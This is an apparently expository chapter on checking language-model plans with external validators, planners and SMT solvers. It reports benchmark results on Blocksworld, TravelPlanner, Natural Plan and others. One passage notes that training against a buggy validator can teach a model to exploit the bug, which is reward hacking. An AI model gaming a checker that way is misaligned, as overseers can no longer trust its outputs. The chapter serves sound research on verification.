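The earliest test of the loop, in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023), came before the framework had been fully set out. It used 50 tasks from each of three domains, and GPT-4 had already failed every task once. VAL checked each new plan, and a program turned its findings into the next prompt, for up to fifteen rounds. GPT-4 then solved 41 of the 50 Blocksworld tasks (82%) and 35 of the 50 in Logistics (70%), where trucks move parcels within cities and planes move them between cities. The solved tasks took between three and four rounds of feedback on average.

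These percentages exclude the tasks that GPT-4 solved on its first attempt, which were 34% of Blocksworld tasks and 14% of Logistics tasks. If the 50 failures in each domain were typical, the full loop would solve about 88% of Blocksworld tasks and 74% of Logistics tasks.

The third domain was Blocksworld with misleading names, such as "attack" for picking up a block. GPT-4 solved only 5 of 50 problems. Renaming doesn't affect VAL's checks, so the loop was as sound as before, but the model rarely proposed a plan that could pass.

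People were less reliable than VAL at catching wrong plans. In the same paper, 48 participants solved a Blocksworld task with a suggestion from GPT-4. Three accepted a wrong suggestion, and two of those submitted it as their plan.

Later experiments moved to more everyday problems. TravelPlanner, a benchmark that Xie and colleagues released in 2024, consists of requests for complete itineraries, such as a three-day trip from Washington to Myrtle Beach on a budget of $1,400. The plan must name flights, meals, sights and rooms from a supplied database. According to *HiMAP-Travel* (2026), there are 13 rules, eight based on common sense and five called "hard constraints". A plan counts towards the final pass rate only if it satisfies all 13. All 13 can be hard in LLM-Modulo's sense, since a program can test each one. The benchmark has 45 training, 180 validation and 1,000 test requests, according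 to *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026).

Gundawar and colleagues ran the 180 validation requests with the relevant data already in the prompt, and used the benchmark's own scoring code as the critics. For the Myrtle Beach trip, GPT-4o-mini chose the "Cozy Brooklyn Room - Next to Pratt Institute", and the critics flagged the booking for breaking the room's minimum-stay rule. They did not flag its location, because the database lists the room in Myrtle Beach. Even a perfect score on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a real traveller would find the room.

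They also tested three sets of tasks from another benchmark, Natural Plan. Trip Planning asks for a route through three to ten cities with limited direct flights, and Calendar Scheduling asks for a meeting time that suits everyone. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved in one attempt and after up to ten rounds.

| Model | TravelPlanner | Trip Planning | Meeting Planning | Calendar Scheduling |
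|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3 → 15 | 6 → 12 | 33 → 52 | 37 → 62 |
| GPT-4o | 8 → 24 | 3 → 40 | 49 → 60 | 56 → 83 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 → 25 | 39 → 47 | 57 → 70 | 73 → 89 |

The loop helped every model in every domain, though the gains were smaller on the largest tasks. With ten cities to visit, it raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's correct routes from 8 to 15 out of 200.

Critics need testing too. Natural Plan's marking code for calendar tasks accepted only one answer per task, although some tasks have several, so Gundawar and colleagues changed it to accept any valid time. They also had GPT-4-Turbo write critics from a description of the rules, and after small corrections these worked as well as the existing ones.

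OpenAI's o1 models, released in September 2024, write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Valmeekam and colleagues put them in the loop on harder tasks and kept track of the bills. These are the results for o1-preview, with the cost per solved task worked out from their totals:

| Tasks | Solved in one try | Solved in the loop | Rounds | Total cost | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
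| Blocksworld, plans of 20 or more steps (110) | 24% | 98% | 7 | $52 → $139 | $2.00 → $1.29 |
| Sokoban (55) | 13% | 44% | 7 | $43 → $203 | $6.13 → $8.47 |
| Graph colouring, 20 points (50) | 64% | 94% | 10 | $27 → $56 | $0.83 → $1.19 |
| TravelPlanner (180) | 10% | 65% | 10 | $68 → $432 | $3.79 → $3.69 |
| Trip Planning, ten cities (200) | 4% | 16% | 4 | $131 → $535 | $16.41 → $17.27 |

In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse, one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The loop cost two to six times as much as a single try, but it solved enough extra tasks that the cost per solution changed by less than half. The Trip Planning runs ended after four rounds because they were getting too expensive.

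A cheap model in a loop can also outperform a more expensive model used alone. On Calendar Scheduling, o1-mini alone solved 94% of the tasks for $2.70, while GPT-4o-mini in a loop of up to 50 rounds solved 97% for $2.48. A critic approved every answer that GPT-4o-mini returned.

All these models are now old. Wizwand's *Planning on TravelPlanner (Pass@1)*, a web table of published results dated April 2026, lists GPT-5-Chat as solving 39% of requests without help and 59% with the best of the listed methods. The table doesn't give the details of each test, so it is only a rough guide to how much models' unaided performance has improved.

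Some newer work uses the name "LLM-Modulo" for a different set-up. In *SokoBench* (2026), reasoning models write a PDDL problem and a planner solves it, so the models no longer propose plans. Kambhampati and colleagues had presented their framework as an alternative to this arrangement, which they thought reduced the model to a translator.

### Feedback, or just more tries?

A loop gives the model information about its mistakes and more attempts, and either or both could explain a rising score. Stechly and colleagues separated the two with GPT-4, on 100 tasks per domain. In some runs, the prompt included earlier attempts and objections to them, with the objections at one of three levels of detail, for up to fifteen rounds. In others, GPT-4 got only the original prompt each time, without its earlier attempts. Sound checkers decided when to stop in every run.

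| Tasks solved out of 100 | One try | "Wrong" only | First error | All errors | 15 fresh tries | 25 fresh tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 (arithmetic puzzle) | 5 | 36 | 38 | – | 28 | 42 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 38 | 37 | 34 | 40 | 44 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 60 | 87 | 83 | 68 | 72 |
| Blocksworld, false names | 4 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 14 |

Stechly and colleagues concluded that the content of the feedback matters little, and that most of the gain comes from having enough guesses and a sound checker. That fits three of the four rows, but not Blocksworld, where naming the first error solved 27 more tasks than saying only "wrong", and 15 more than making 25 fresh tries. A gap of that size is very unlikely to be due to chance. Fresh tries do take less compute, because the prompt doesn't grow with every failure.

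The o1 experiments had no such comparison, but we can compare the loop with the most that independent tries could have solved. On TravelPlanner, o1-mini solved 1.7% of the requests in one try. Ten independent tries averaging that success rate could solve at most 15%, and the loop solved 41%. On the long Blocksworld tasks, seven independent tries by o1-preview could solve at most 85%, and the loop solved 98%. Even allowing for the small samples, something in the prompts must have helped. Part of it may have been as simple as a reminder to put the answer in the right format.

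Gundawar and colleagues tried several variations with GPT-4o-mini on Calendar Scheduling. The model scored consistently lower when told only that a time didn't work than when given full feedback, but naming just the first problem worked about as well as naming them all. In a separate test, showing the model up to about ten of its earlier failed answers helped, but including the feedback on those answers made no significant difference. These two findings are hard to reconcile unless only the latest feedback matters.

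Acting on a critic's objection had a larger effect than passing the objection on to the model. When a TravelPlanner critic ruled out a room, the controller deleted that room from the data in the next prompt. GPT-4o's score rose from 21% to 36%, but GPT-4o-mini's barely changed.

More recent experiments mostly favour detailed feedback. *Verifier-guided discovery of exact high-order mimetic operators with large language models* (2026) had language models write programs that construct formulas for numerical simulation. An external checker accepted 55% of the programs when the models saw full measurements of earlier attempts, and 17% when they had no archive of attempts. Random search reached 13%. In *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation* (2026), people judged computer-generated room layouts. Pass-or-fail feedback raised the share they approved by 42% on average,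 and detailed feedback raised it by 66%. The checker combined fallible language-model judges, so its feedback can be useful but doesn't guarantee a correct layout.

One plausible reason feedback helps with ordinary Blocksworld but not with graph colouring is that a mistake in a plan is often local. Adding a missing step can leave the rest of the plan intact, while recolouring one point tends to cause a clash somewhere else. The model also has to interpret the feedback, which may be why the same feedback didn't help with Blocksworld when the names were changed.

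If that is right, objections should identify the cause of a failure as well as the step where it shows. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Goal-Directed Reasoning with Critique-Centric Refinement for LLM-Symbolic Planning*, built a critic along these lines. VAL finds the failure, and the critic then sorts it into one of three types, which the truck can illustrate:

- **Missing support.** Nothing makes the condition true. Driving from A to C needs road(A, C), which isn't in the initial state and which no action adds.
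- **Incorrect ordering.** The right action comes too late. The truck drives to C only after the plan has it unload there.
- **Threatened support.** The condition was true, but an earlier step destroyed it. The truck drives away from A, and the next step is to load at A.

A language model trained for the purpose then inserts, deletes, replaces or reorders steps near the fault. Across eight planning domains, the complete system solved more tasks on average than the methods Liu and colleagues compared it with. This result also reflects the training of the model that writes the first draft, so it doesn't measure the effect of the critic alone.

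Feedback can also carry over from one task to the next. Kumar and Cohen (2026), in *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners*, had DeepSeek V3 find routes through two rooms on an 8 × 8 grid. During a training phase, a simulator located the first illegal move in each route, and the correct list of moves from that square was added to the prompt for all later tasks. After 60 training tasks, 89% of new routes were valid, compared with 59% for the best alternative. Complete worked examples, which used ten times as much text, produced successful routes only 9% of the time. However, no checker is used after training, and 11% of the routes still went through a wall or off the grid, so the model's output is still not safe to use unchecked.

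### Checking while the model writes

The critics described so far check only complete plans. A validator can also test each action as soon as the model writes it, because whether an action is applicable depends only on the steps before it.

Checking each step as it is written can greatly reduce the number of steps the model has to write. Take the 42-step plan that moves twenty parcels from A to C, and suppose (the figure is invented) that the model gets each step right with probability 0.95. A complete plan is then correct 12% of the time, so getting a correct one takes between eight and nine attempts on average, or about 360 steps. If a validator catches each wrong step at once and the model rewrites only that step, it writes 44 steps on average.

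*Enhancing GPT-based Planning Policies by Model-based Plan Validation* (Rossetti, Tummolo and colleagues, first published in 2024) tries this with PlanGPT, a small language model trained from scratch on planning tasks, with a separate version for each domain. PlanGPT writes plans by beam search, extending several partial plans in parallel (ten here) and keeping the most probable. Whenever a partial plan gains a complete action, the validator tests it. If a precondition fails, the validator sets that partial plan's probability to zero, and another takes its place.

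Rossetti and colleagues tested eight domains with more than 6,000 tasks in each. Compared with ordinary beam search, using the validator raised the share of solved tasks from 64% to 80% in Logistics, from 80% to 88% in Driverlog and from 91% to 97% in Depots. In Blocksworld, ordinary beam search already solved almost all the tasks. The checks added four or five seconds to runs that typically took ten seconds.

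No plan with a violated precondition got through, but some plans never reached the goal. The number of these rose in two domains, from 1,126 to 1,360 in Logistics and from 75 to 189 in Depots. For example, the truck can drive from A to B without the parcel. The validator accepts this step because its preconditions hold, but no road leads back to A, so the goal can no longer be reached. Testing preconditions can't detect such a dead end, whereas a loop that checks complete plans rejects the plan and starts again from the beginning.

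*State-Centric Decision Process* (2026) has the same limitation on TravelPlanner. Its program offers the language model only flights, rooms and restaurants that satisfy the rules so far, so any choice is valid when the model makes it. The system can retry the current choice but can't go back to an earlier one, so it can't recover if an expensive room on the first night leaves too little money for the last.

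Pruning also requires access to the model while it generates text. A loop that checks complete plans needs only the finished answer, so it works with any commercial chatbot.

### When a planner would do

If a full domain model exists, a planner can use it to find a plan, so there seems to be little reason to pay for a language model to propose one. Valmeekam and colleagues report that o1-preview solved 98% of 600 small Blocksworld tasks, at an average of 40 seconds per task and about $42 per 100 tasks. Fast Downward, a free planner running on a personal computer, solved all 600 at an average of 0.12 seconds each.

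Kambhampati and colleagues concede that where a planner can solve the problem, using it can be orders of magnitude more efficient than the loop. But they argue that many real problems don't fit any one planner's language, and that critics are easier to combine than planners. A delivery firm that already uses VAL could add a second critic for the legal limits on driving hours and a third for customers' opening times. Each checks the same plan, and if all three are sound, a plan that passes them all meets all three sets of requirements. Two planners are harder to combine, because a route from one and a timetable from the other may be incompatible. NASA's mission planning works somewhat like the system of critics, with specialists and programs each approving a plan by their own criteria. The loop also suits programming, since no ready-made solver could replace the programmer.

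The reply is sound where it applies, but most of the evidence comes from domains where it doesn't. Blocksworld, Logistics and Sokoban all have complete models that planners can use. TravelPlanner is a better example, although a single program contains all 13 of its rules, so a solver could in principle use them too.

A language model can still help a planner. Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues gave GPT-4's faulty plans to LPG, a planner that starts from a draft and repairs it. In Logistics, LPG needed an average of 51 search steps when it started from GPT-4's draft, 78 from an empty plan and 144 from a random one. In a version of Blocksworld with false names, GPT-4's draft was no better than an empty plan. Every plan LPG returned was valid because LPG is sound.

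Combining critics also reduces the share of candidates accepted, because each new critic rejects some that the others would accept. If a plan satisfies each of 13 rules with probability 0.9, independently, it satisfies all of them only 25% of the time. Wizwand's *Planning on TravelPlanner Medium* lists a method called EvoAgent that passes 76% of the individual common-sense checks. Only 17% of its plans pass all the common-sense checks, and 3% pass the other checks as well.

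## What a check adds when the language model plans well

Researchers give two reasons for running a language model's plans through an outside checker. The first is that language models can't plan. The second is that however well they plan, valid and invalid plans look alike until somebody checks them. People often conflate these reasons, but the second can still hold even if better models make the first one false.

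### Eight domains and 360 new tasks

Corrêa and colleagues ran the best test of the claim that language models cannot plan. They first published results in November 2025 and added newer models in 2026. They took eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition and generated 45 new tasks in each, some with as many as 477 blocks to stack or 470 passengers for a lift to deliver. Each model got one attempt per task and no tools. The prompt contained the domain and the task in PDDL, a checklist of common mistakes, and two worked examples from other domains. They checked every plan with VAL.

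The table shows how many of the 360 tasks each system solved. For the last column, random strings replaced all the names in the PDDL files.

| | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best planner | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 155 | 146 |

GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT in 2022, solved none. Gemini 3.1 Pro is the newest model in the study, and nobody appears to have published results from the same test for later models.

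GPT-5 and LAMA solved nearly the same number of tasks in total, but their results differed by domain. LAMA solved more tasks in five of the eight domains. Its largest lead was in Rovers, where vehicles on another planet collect samples and send back data. LAMA solved 34 of those tasks and GPT-5 solved 14. GPT-5 made up the difference in just two domains. It solved 38 tasks to LAMA's 18 in Childsnack, which involves making sandwiches for children with allergies, and all 45 to LAMA's 15 in Spanner.

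The Spanner domain shows how a language model can beat a planner. A worker walks down a one-way path to a gate, and each spanner lying along the path can tighten only one nut. A person sees at once that the worker should pick up every spanner on the way. The planner LAMA estimates the distance to the goal partly by ignoring deletes, which means it treats a used spanner as still usable and one spanner as enough for all the nuts. By the time the search reaches a state where the worker has too few spanners, the worker can't go back.

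The models also produced several valid plans with more than 500 steps. If errors are independent, a model has to get each step right 99.86% of the time to complete half of its 500-step plans correctly.

Planning with a language model can take far more resources than planning with LAMA. LAMA ran on one processor core with 8 gigabytes of memory and a limit of 30 minutes per task. DeepSeek R1 needs an estimated 1,000 gigabytes or more of graphics-card memory, and the GPT-5 experiments cost about $100. DeepSeek R1 worked for more than half an hour on a few tasks with random names, and all of those answers were wrong.

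### What renaming shows

A model might score well because the tasks were in its training data. Corrêa and colleagues reduced this risk by generating new tasks, whose answers are unlikely to be online, but every large model has been trained on text about Blocksworld. Replacing the names in the tasks, which researchers call obfuscation, makes it harder for a model to use what it learned from that text and doesn't affect a planner. If a model's score falls after obfuscation, the model was relying partly on the names.

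After renaming, GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer tasks and DeepSeek R1 about two fifths fewer, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 6% fewer. Renaming leaves the structure of a domain intact, so a model could still identify Blocksworld from the rule that some objects can move only when nothing is on top of them, and then apply a strategy from its training data. A small loss therefore rules out dependence on familiar words but not on familiar strategies, although applying a known strategy to a new task is a good way to plan.

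Results for single domains are noisy. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 21 Blocksworld tasks with ordinary names and 28 with random ones. In Spanner, it solved 30 with ordinary names and 39 with random ones. Random strings contain no hints, so either the ordinary names were misleading or much of the difference was due to chance, since the model attempted each task only once.

*When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, October 2026) changes the names in planning tasks by degrees and separates two sources of difficulty, the structure of a task and how easily a model can interpret its vocabulary. The study measures structural difficulty by the length of the shortest plan, which a planning heuristic estimates well without training. The heuristic assumes that actions never make a fact false, counts the rounds of actions needed before each unmet goal could first become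 true, and adds up the counts. Across three domains, its ranking of tasks had an average correlation of 0.93 with the true ranking, compared with 0.40 for a learned model that the researchers built for the purpose.

They then gave Qwen 2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, the same 40 Blocksworld tasks with more and more of the names replaced by meaningless tokens:

| Share of names replaced | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
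|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved out of 40 | 27 | 25 | 19 | 15 | 16 |

Only the vocabulary of the tasks changed, so that change explains the loss of eleven solutions, apart from chance. The same paper also reports an opposite result. On separate samples of 40 tasks, Qwen solved 30% of ordinary Blocksworld tasks and 35% of tasks from a renamed version. The researchers have no explanation for this, and they make no claim about frontier models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's small loss is a reason not to assume that all models are as sensitive to vocabulary as Qwen.

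### The dispute over "cannot plan"

Kambhampati and colleagues' view that language models can't plan became harder to defend when OpenAI's o1 did much better than earlier models on PlanBench, the group's own collection of planning tests. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (LRMs are large reasoning models, such as o1), the group called this a "quantum improvement" but pointed out that o1 was still far from solving the whole benchmark. The paper also raised questions about accuracy, efficiency and guarantees, the last of which a better score can't settle.

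There is also a theoretical argument that language models are often unable to plan. *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* (2026) points out that a model which turns a description directly into a plan has to interpret the description and find a path through the possible states at the same time. The number of candidate plans grows exponentially with their length, while a model's computation grows only with roughly the square of the length of the text, so the model often can't search the space of plans.

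That is right about exhaustive search, but many tasks don't need it. Any ordinary Blocksworld task can be solved by putting every block on the table, then building the required towers from the bottom up. The number of steps this takes is proportional to the number of blocks, however many states there are. A reasoning model can also write thousands of words before answering, which gives it more computation. If a task does require exponential search, a planner will run out of time too, as the best one did on some of the 360 tasks.

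In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) found signs that Gemini 3 Pro follows something like an algorithm. In large Blocksworld tasks, it used about 47 tokens (fragments of words) of reasoning per step of the shortest plan, regardless of task size. It also solved many tasks after the researchers rewrote them as abstract graph puzzles with no blocks or towers. They report that the model outperforms classical planners, but the comparison is weak because they gave the planners only 60 seconds per task.

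In other experiments, the models planned poorly. In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, Schepanowski and Ling (2025) tested four models on the 8-puzzle, in which eight numbered tiles slide around a 3 × 3 frame. Even when a program supplied only the legal moves, no model solved a single puzzle. The models looped or made moves that brought them no closer to the goal. The 8-puzzle has only 181,440 reachable positions, so an ordinary search program solves it almost instantly. In *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025), OpenAI's o3 did no better than random guessing on proof-planning problems that required looking 300 steps ahead.

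Some language models of 2026 can plan by any ordinary standard, since one system solved more new competition tasks than the best planner in the comparison. The failures show that a model's ability in one domain, or on tasks of one size, does little to predict its ability in other domains or at other sizes. Anyone relying on a model without a checker would need to know which domains and task sizes it can handle.

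### What a wrong plan looks like

Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 tasks, and the best planner failed on 126. A sound planner returns no plan when it fails, so the user has nothing to act on, but a language model may return either nothing or an invalid plan. Corrêa and colleagues counted a task as solved when the output contained a plan that passed VAL, and they didn't sort the failures into types. Without VAL, a user could have received up to 115 invalid plans among the 360 answers.

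In the hardest series of tasks in Bohnet and colleagues' study, Gemini 3 Pro solved 16 of 33, each with a shortest possible plan. The results list no plan for eight of the other 17 tasks and an invalid plan for nine. Five of the invalid plans were exactly as long as a shortest valid plan, including one with 1,284 steps. A reader could not have told from that plan's length or format that it was invalid.

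The failures are also hard to predict from the size of the task. In a series with steadily taller towers, the model solved tasks whose shortest plans were 275, 373, 405, 479, 557 and 619 steps, but failed at 301, 455 and 499. In the graph version of the hardest series, it failed on the easiest task, which needs 22 steps, and solved the one that needs 1,284. A firm that tested the model on small tasks and then trusted it on those would have missed the 22-step failure.

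Failed attempts tended to use more reasoning tokens, so a user could be more suspicious of plans that come from an unusually long chain of reasoning. A short chain would still not prove that a plan is correct.

In two experiments, language models rarely flagged their own planning failures. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) gave four models 50 tasks described in ordinary English, each with a hidden PDDL model behind it. The models could answer with a plan or declare the task unsolvable. Across six prompt styles, they failed on solvable tasks nearly 600 times when asked for a complete plan, and 89% of those failures contained an action whose preconditions didn't hold. Only once in the whole study did a model wrongly say that a solvable task had no plan. In the renaming experiment, Qwen was also allowed to answer that it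 had no plan, but it never did, even when most of its plans were wrong.

Letting the models check the current state before acting didn't help. In a second part of the study by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, the models acted one step at a time and could ask for the state whenever they liked. The best score fell from 31 of 40 tasks to 16, even though this setup is in principle no harder, since a model could write the whole plan first and then carry it out. The models asked for the state before only 7% of their actions, although the instructions advised them to ask when unsure.

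Those four models came out before reasoning models became standard. Newer models devote much of their reasoning to checking their own work, but this checking is less effective than it looks. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) examined four reasoning models and found that over 90% of their revisions did not change whether the answer was right. Some of those revisions harmlessly confirmed a right first answer, but few revisions turned a wrong answer into a right one. A model can also find a valid plan while reasoning and then fail to give it as the final answer, as *SafeInferCom* (2026) describes in robot planning. Reading the reasoning therefore can't replace checking the final plan.

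### Tasks with no solution

Models do especially badly when no plan exists. In Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues' study, ten of the 50 tasks were unsolvable, usually because the researchers had made a small change to a solvable one, such as removing the only truck in the destination city. The models recognised that no plan existed in 32 of 360 attempts, or 9%. More than half of the correct answers to requests for a complete plan came from a single task, in which a robot's grippers could never pick anything up. Even the reasoning model o1-preview recognised only 27% of the unsolvable problems in the Blocksworld test described earlier.

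Training may be part of the reason. According to *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (2025), models don't learn to detect unsolvable problems unless their training includes some. When the researchers penalised unnecessary refusals without adding unsolvable problems, the models stopped refusing altogether.

VAL would reject any plan for such a task, but the user would need an unsolvability certificate to know when to stop trying.

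### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose a model produces valid plans 99% of the time. A firm that gets 1,000 plans a day from it will receive about ten invalid ones, and won't know which they are without checking. If twenty trucks each need a plan every day and the errors are independent, all twenty plans will be valid on only about 82% of days.

A better model does make each check less valuable. If a share q of plans is valid and carrying out an invalid one costs L, a check on one plan saves (1 − q)L on average. With q = 99.9% and L = $500, that is 50 cents, still far more than it costs to run VAL for a fraction of a second. The larger expense is the domain model, which somebody has to write. If that costs $5,000, it pays for itself after 100 plans from a model that is right 90% of the time, and after 10,000 plans from one that is right 99.9% of the time. (All these figures are invented.)

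Progress in language models can therefore weaken the second argument. For a handful of low-stakes plans from a very reliable language model, writing a domain model may not be worth the effort. The case for checking remains strong where the domain model already exists or a single invalid plan could injure somebody. A firm also can't easily find out that its language model is right 99.9% of the time without checking thousands of its plans.

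### Validators as teachers

A validator can also help during training by grading the model's plans. *Teaching LLMs to Plan* (Verma, La and colleagues, 2025) applies a version of this, called PDDL-INSTRUCT, to GPT-4 and Llama-3-8B, a small open model.

The training has two phases. First the model trains on tasks with correct and deliberately faulty plans, along with explanations of why each step works or fails. Then it writes its own plans, listing the atoms that are true before and after each action. VAL checks each step, and training uses the results to adjust the model, once to improve the individual steps and once to improve the final plans. The cycle of writing, checking and adjusting runs up to 15 times.

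The table shows how many of 100 test tasks Llama-3-8B solved in each domain. The last two columns show results when VAL reported only whether each action was valid and when it also gave the reason.

| Domain | Before training | First phase only | Both phases, valid or invalid | Both phases, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 28 | 78 | 89 | 94 |
| Logistics | 11 | 23 | 72 | 79 |
| Blocksworld, false names | 1 | 32 | 49 | 64 |

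Giving reasons helped most in the version with false names, where it added 15 solved tasks. In the earlier experiments that fed objections back to GPT-4 through the prompt, detailed feedback made no such difference in that version. A model may be able to learn from detailed objections over many examples even if it can't use them when they are in its prompt.

PlanBench has only these three domains, so the results don't show how the trained model would do in a domain unlike them. Verma and colleagues also left out the more complicated features of PDDL, such as actions with durations. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) uses VAL's verdict more directly, as the reward in reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes rewarded outputs more likely.

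A sound validator never rewards an invalid plan, but one with a bug sometimes will, and training can then teach the model to exploit the bug. VAL mixes up names that run together. This never mattered in competitions, but it could matter in training, where the model gets a reward each time it produces such a case.

Even if VAL marks every earlier plan correctly, the model's next plan may still be invalid. Verma and colleagues describe their method as robust against reasoning that sounds plausible but contradicts itself, because VAL checks every step. That holds during training, but in the final test VAL only scored the plans and sent the model no feedback. Six of the 100 Blocksworld plans were invalid, as were 36 of the 100 plans for the version with false names.

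Running VAL again on the finished plan restores the guarantee. Verma and colleagues suggest that, with this check in place, training reduces the number of attempts needed. If all tasks were equally hard, the untrained Llama would need between three and four attempts on average to produce a valid Blocksworld plan, and the trained one would usually need only one.

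## Letting a planner search: plans correct by construction

In the loops described so far, a language model writes plans and a program rejects the bad ones. The model can instead write a formal description of the task, such as a PDDL file, and let a planner or solver find the plan. A sound planner returns only plans that are valid for the task it received, so these plans are correct by construction.

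The value of correctness by construction depends on what the language model writes. If it writes the task, a mistake changes the problem that the planner solves, but if it only advises the planner on where to search first, most mistakes just slow the search.

### Writing the task

In *LLM+P*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 only part of the modelling. A person writes the domain file once. For each task, GPT-4 reads an English description and one worked example, then writes the objects, initial state and goal in PDDL. Fast Downward searches for a plan, and GPT-4 translates the plan into English. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, out of 20 per domain, with a limit of 200 seconds per search.

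| Domain | GPT-4 alone | LLM+P, any plan | LLM+P, optimal plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barman | 0 | 100 | 20 |
| Blocksworld | 30 | 90 | 90 |
| Floortile | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grippers | 50 | 100 | 95 |
| Storage | 25 | 85 | 85 |
| Termes | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Tyreworld | 15 | 90 | 10 |

Fast Downward found a plan for every task in Barman, where a robot mixes cocktails, but when it had to find an optimal plan, it finished only a fifth of the tasks in time. When it does finish, its plan can be better than one GPT-4 writes alone. Liu, Jiang and colleagues had a robot take a bottle of mustard to the pantry and throw away a soup can that was on the way. GPT-4's plan delivered the mustard first and then went back for the can. It scored 31 on the measure the planner minimizes, while the planner's own route scored 22.

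Most of the failures came from faulty problem files. In Floortile, where robots paint a floor, GPT-4 left out the facts that connect the tiles, so the robots could not move and the task had no solution. Without the worked example, GPT-4 produced no usable files in any domain.

A mistake in the task can make it too strict or too permissive. In the truck example, if the language model omits road(B, C), the planner reports that the parcel can't be delivered. If the model adds road(A, C), which doesn't exist, the planner returns "load at A, drive from A to C, unload at C". Running VAL on that plan would catch a bug in the planner but not the nonexistent road, because VAL reads the same task file.

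A task that is too strict in some ways but never too permissive cannot lead to a wrong plan, because every plan it allows also works in reality. It can still rule out working plans, including the best one. If a task is too permissive, its plans are not guaranteed to work.

Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models*, had GPT-4 write the domain models too, for 41 actions in three domains. People described the mistakes in ordinary English (there were 59), and GPT-4 corrected them. The corrected models made it possible to compare searching with checking on equal terms, over 48 tasks:

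| | Household robot | Logistics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 15% | 0% |
| GPT-4 in a loop with VAL, up to 8 rounds of feedback | 48% | 33% |
| Fast Downward | 95% | 100% |

The loop and the planner, Fast Downward, used the same domain model, and neither could return a plan that violated it. The planner found valid plans far more often, while GPT-4 kept proposing the same plan again. The planner's few failures all came from goals that GPT-4 had translated wrongly.

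Later experiments use stronger models. *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) has an agent write both PDDL files. The agent can edit them, run a syntax checker and a planner, and ask another language model whether the plan makes sense. It chooses the order of these steps and can take up to 50. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, the agent solved 95 of 106 tasks from four domains. The same model solved 79 when it reasoned step by step and wrote the plan directly. Two older pipelines that also wrote PDDL solved only 48 and 37, so adding a planner gave worse results than writing the plan directly when the files were bad.

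Nine of the 104 plans that PDDLCoder produced failed when a simulator ran them. Fast Downward's search was sound each time, but either the PDDL files didn't match the simulator or a language model introduced errors while converting the plan into the simulator's action names. In a separate test with correct files, the conversion alone introduced errors into 2 of 106 plans.

*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that the benefit of its system varies widely between language models. The system writes both PDDL files and repairs them for up to four rounds, using error reports from the planner and VAL. On four sets of PlanBench tasks, it raised GPT-5.4's average from 28% to 98%, while Gemini 3 Flash scored about 98% with or without it. On hard Sokoban tasks, it raised GPT-5's score from 34% to 40% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from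 78% to 20%.

GPT-5.4's unaided scores look low for a successor to GPT-5, which matched LAMA on new competition tasks, so the size of its gain may partly reflect how the researchers ran it. The smaller differences mean little because GPT-5-mini graded the results, and its scores for the same GPT-5.4 results varied by up to 12 points across three gradings.

The system made no clear difference to GPT-5.4's performance on Natural Plan's scheduling and travel tasks. La Malfa and colleagues suggest that these tasks depend less on long sequences of actions than on satisfying many constraints at once, which SMT solvers are designed to do.

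### Writing constraints

Planning a trip with an SMT solver requires turning each choice into a variable and each constraint into a formula. Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools*, gave this work to a language model. The model first lists the constraints in English, for example that the first journey is on day 0 and the last on day 4. It then translates each constraint into Python code that looks up flights, rooms and prices and passes the formulas to the solver Z3. If Z3 finds values that satisfy every formula, the model writes up those values as an itinerary.

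GPT-4 with Z3 passed 93% of TravelPlanner's 180 validation requests. The best result from a loop of proposing and checking plans had been 65%, with the much stronger o1-preview. However, people did much of the work by writing the code in the prompt's three worked examples, which covers nearly every type of rule in the benchmark.

Z3 is sound and complete for the formulas it receives, but some itineraries were still wrong. On the 1,000 test requests, Claude 3 Opus with Z3 returned 954 itineraries, of which 939 were correct. The other 15 presumably came from a missing or misstated constraint, or from an error in writing up the answer. Mistral Large passed only 68% overall, mainly because it often returned no itinerary, but 97% of the itineraries it did return were correct.

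A solver can also help when a request is impossible. Suppose a traveller wants a non-stop flight, a total cost of at most $500, a museum visit and a return by Sunday, but the cheapest non-stop ticket is $620. The program attaches a label to each demand. When Z3 finds that the formulas can't all be true, it returns an unsatisfiable core, a set of labels whose demands contradict one another given the prices in the database. Here the core is "non-stop" and "at most $500". The traveller learns that they must change one of those two demands, and that dropping the museum visit alone won't make the trip possible.

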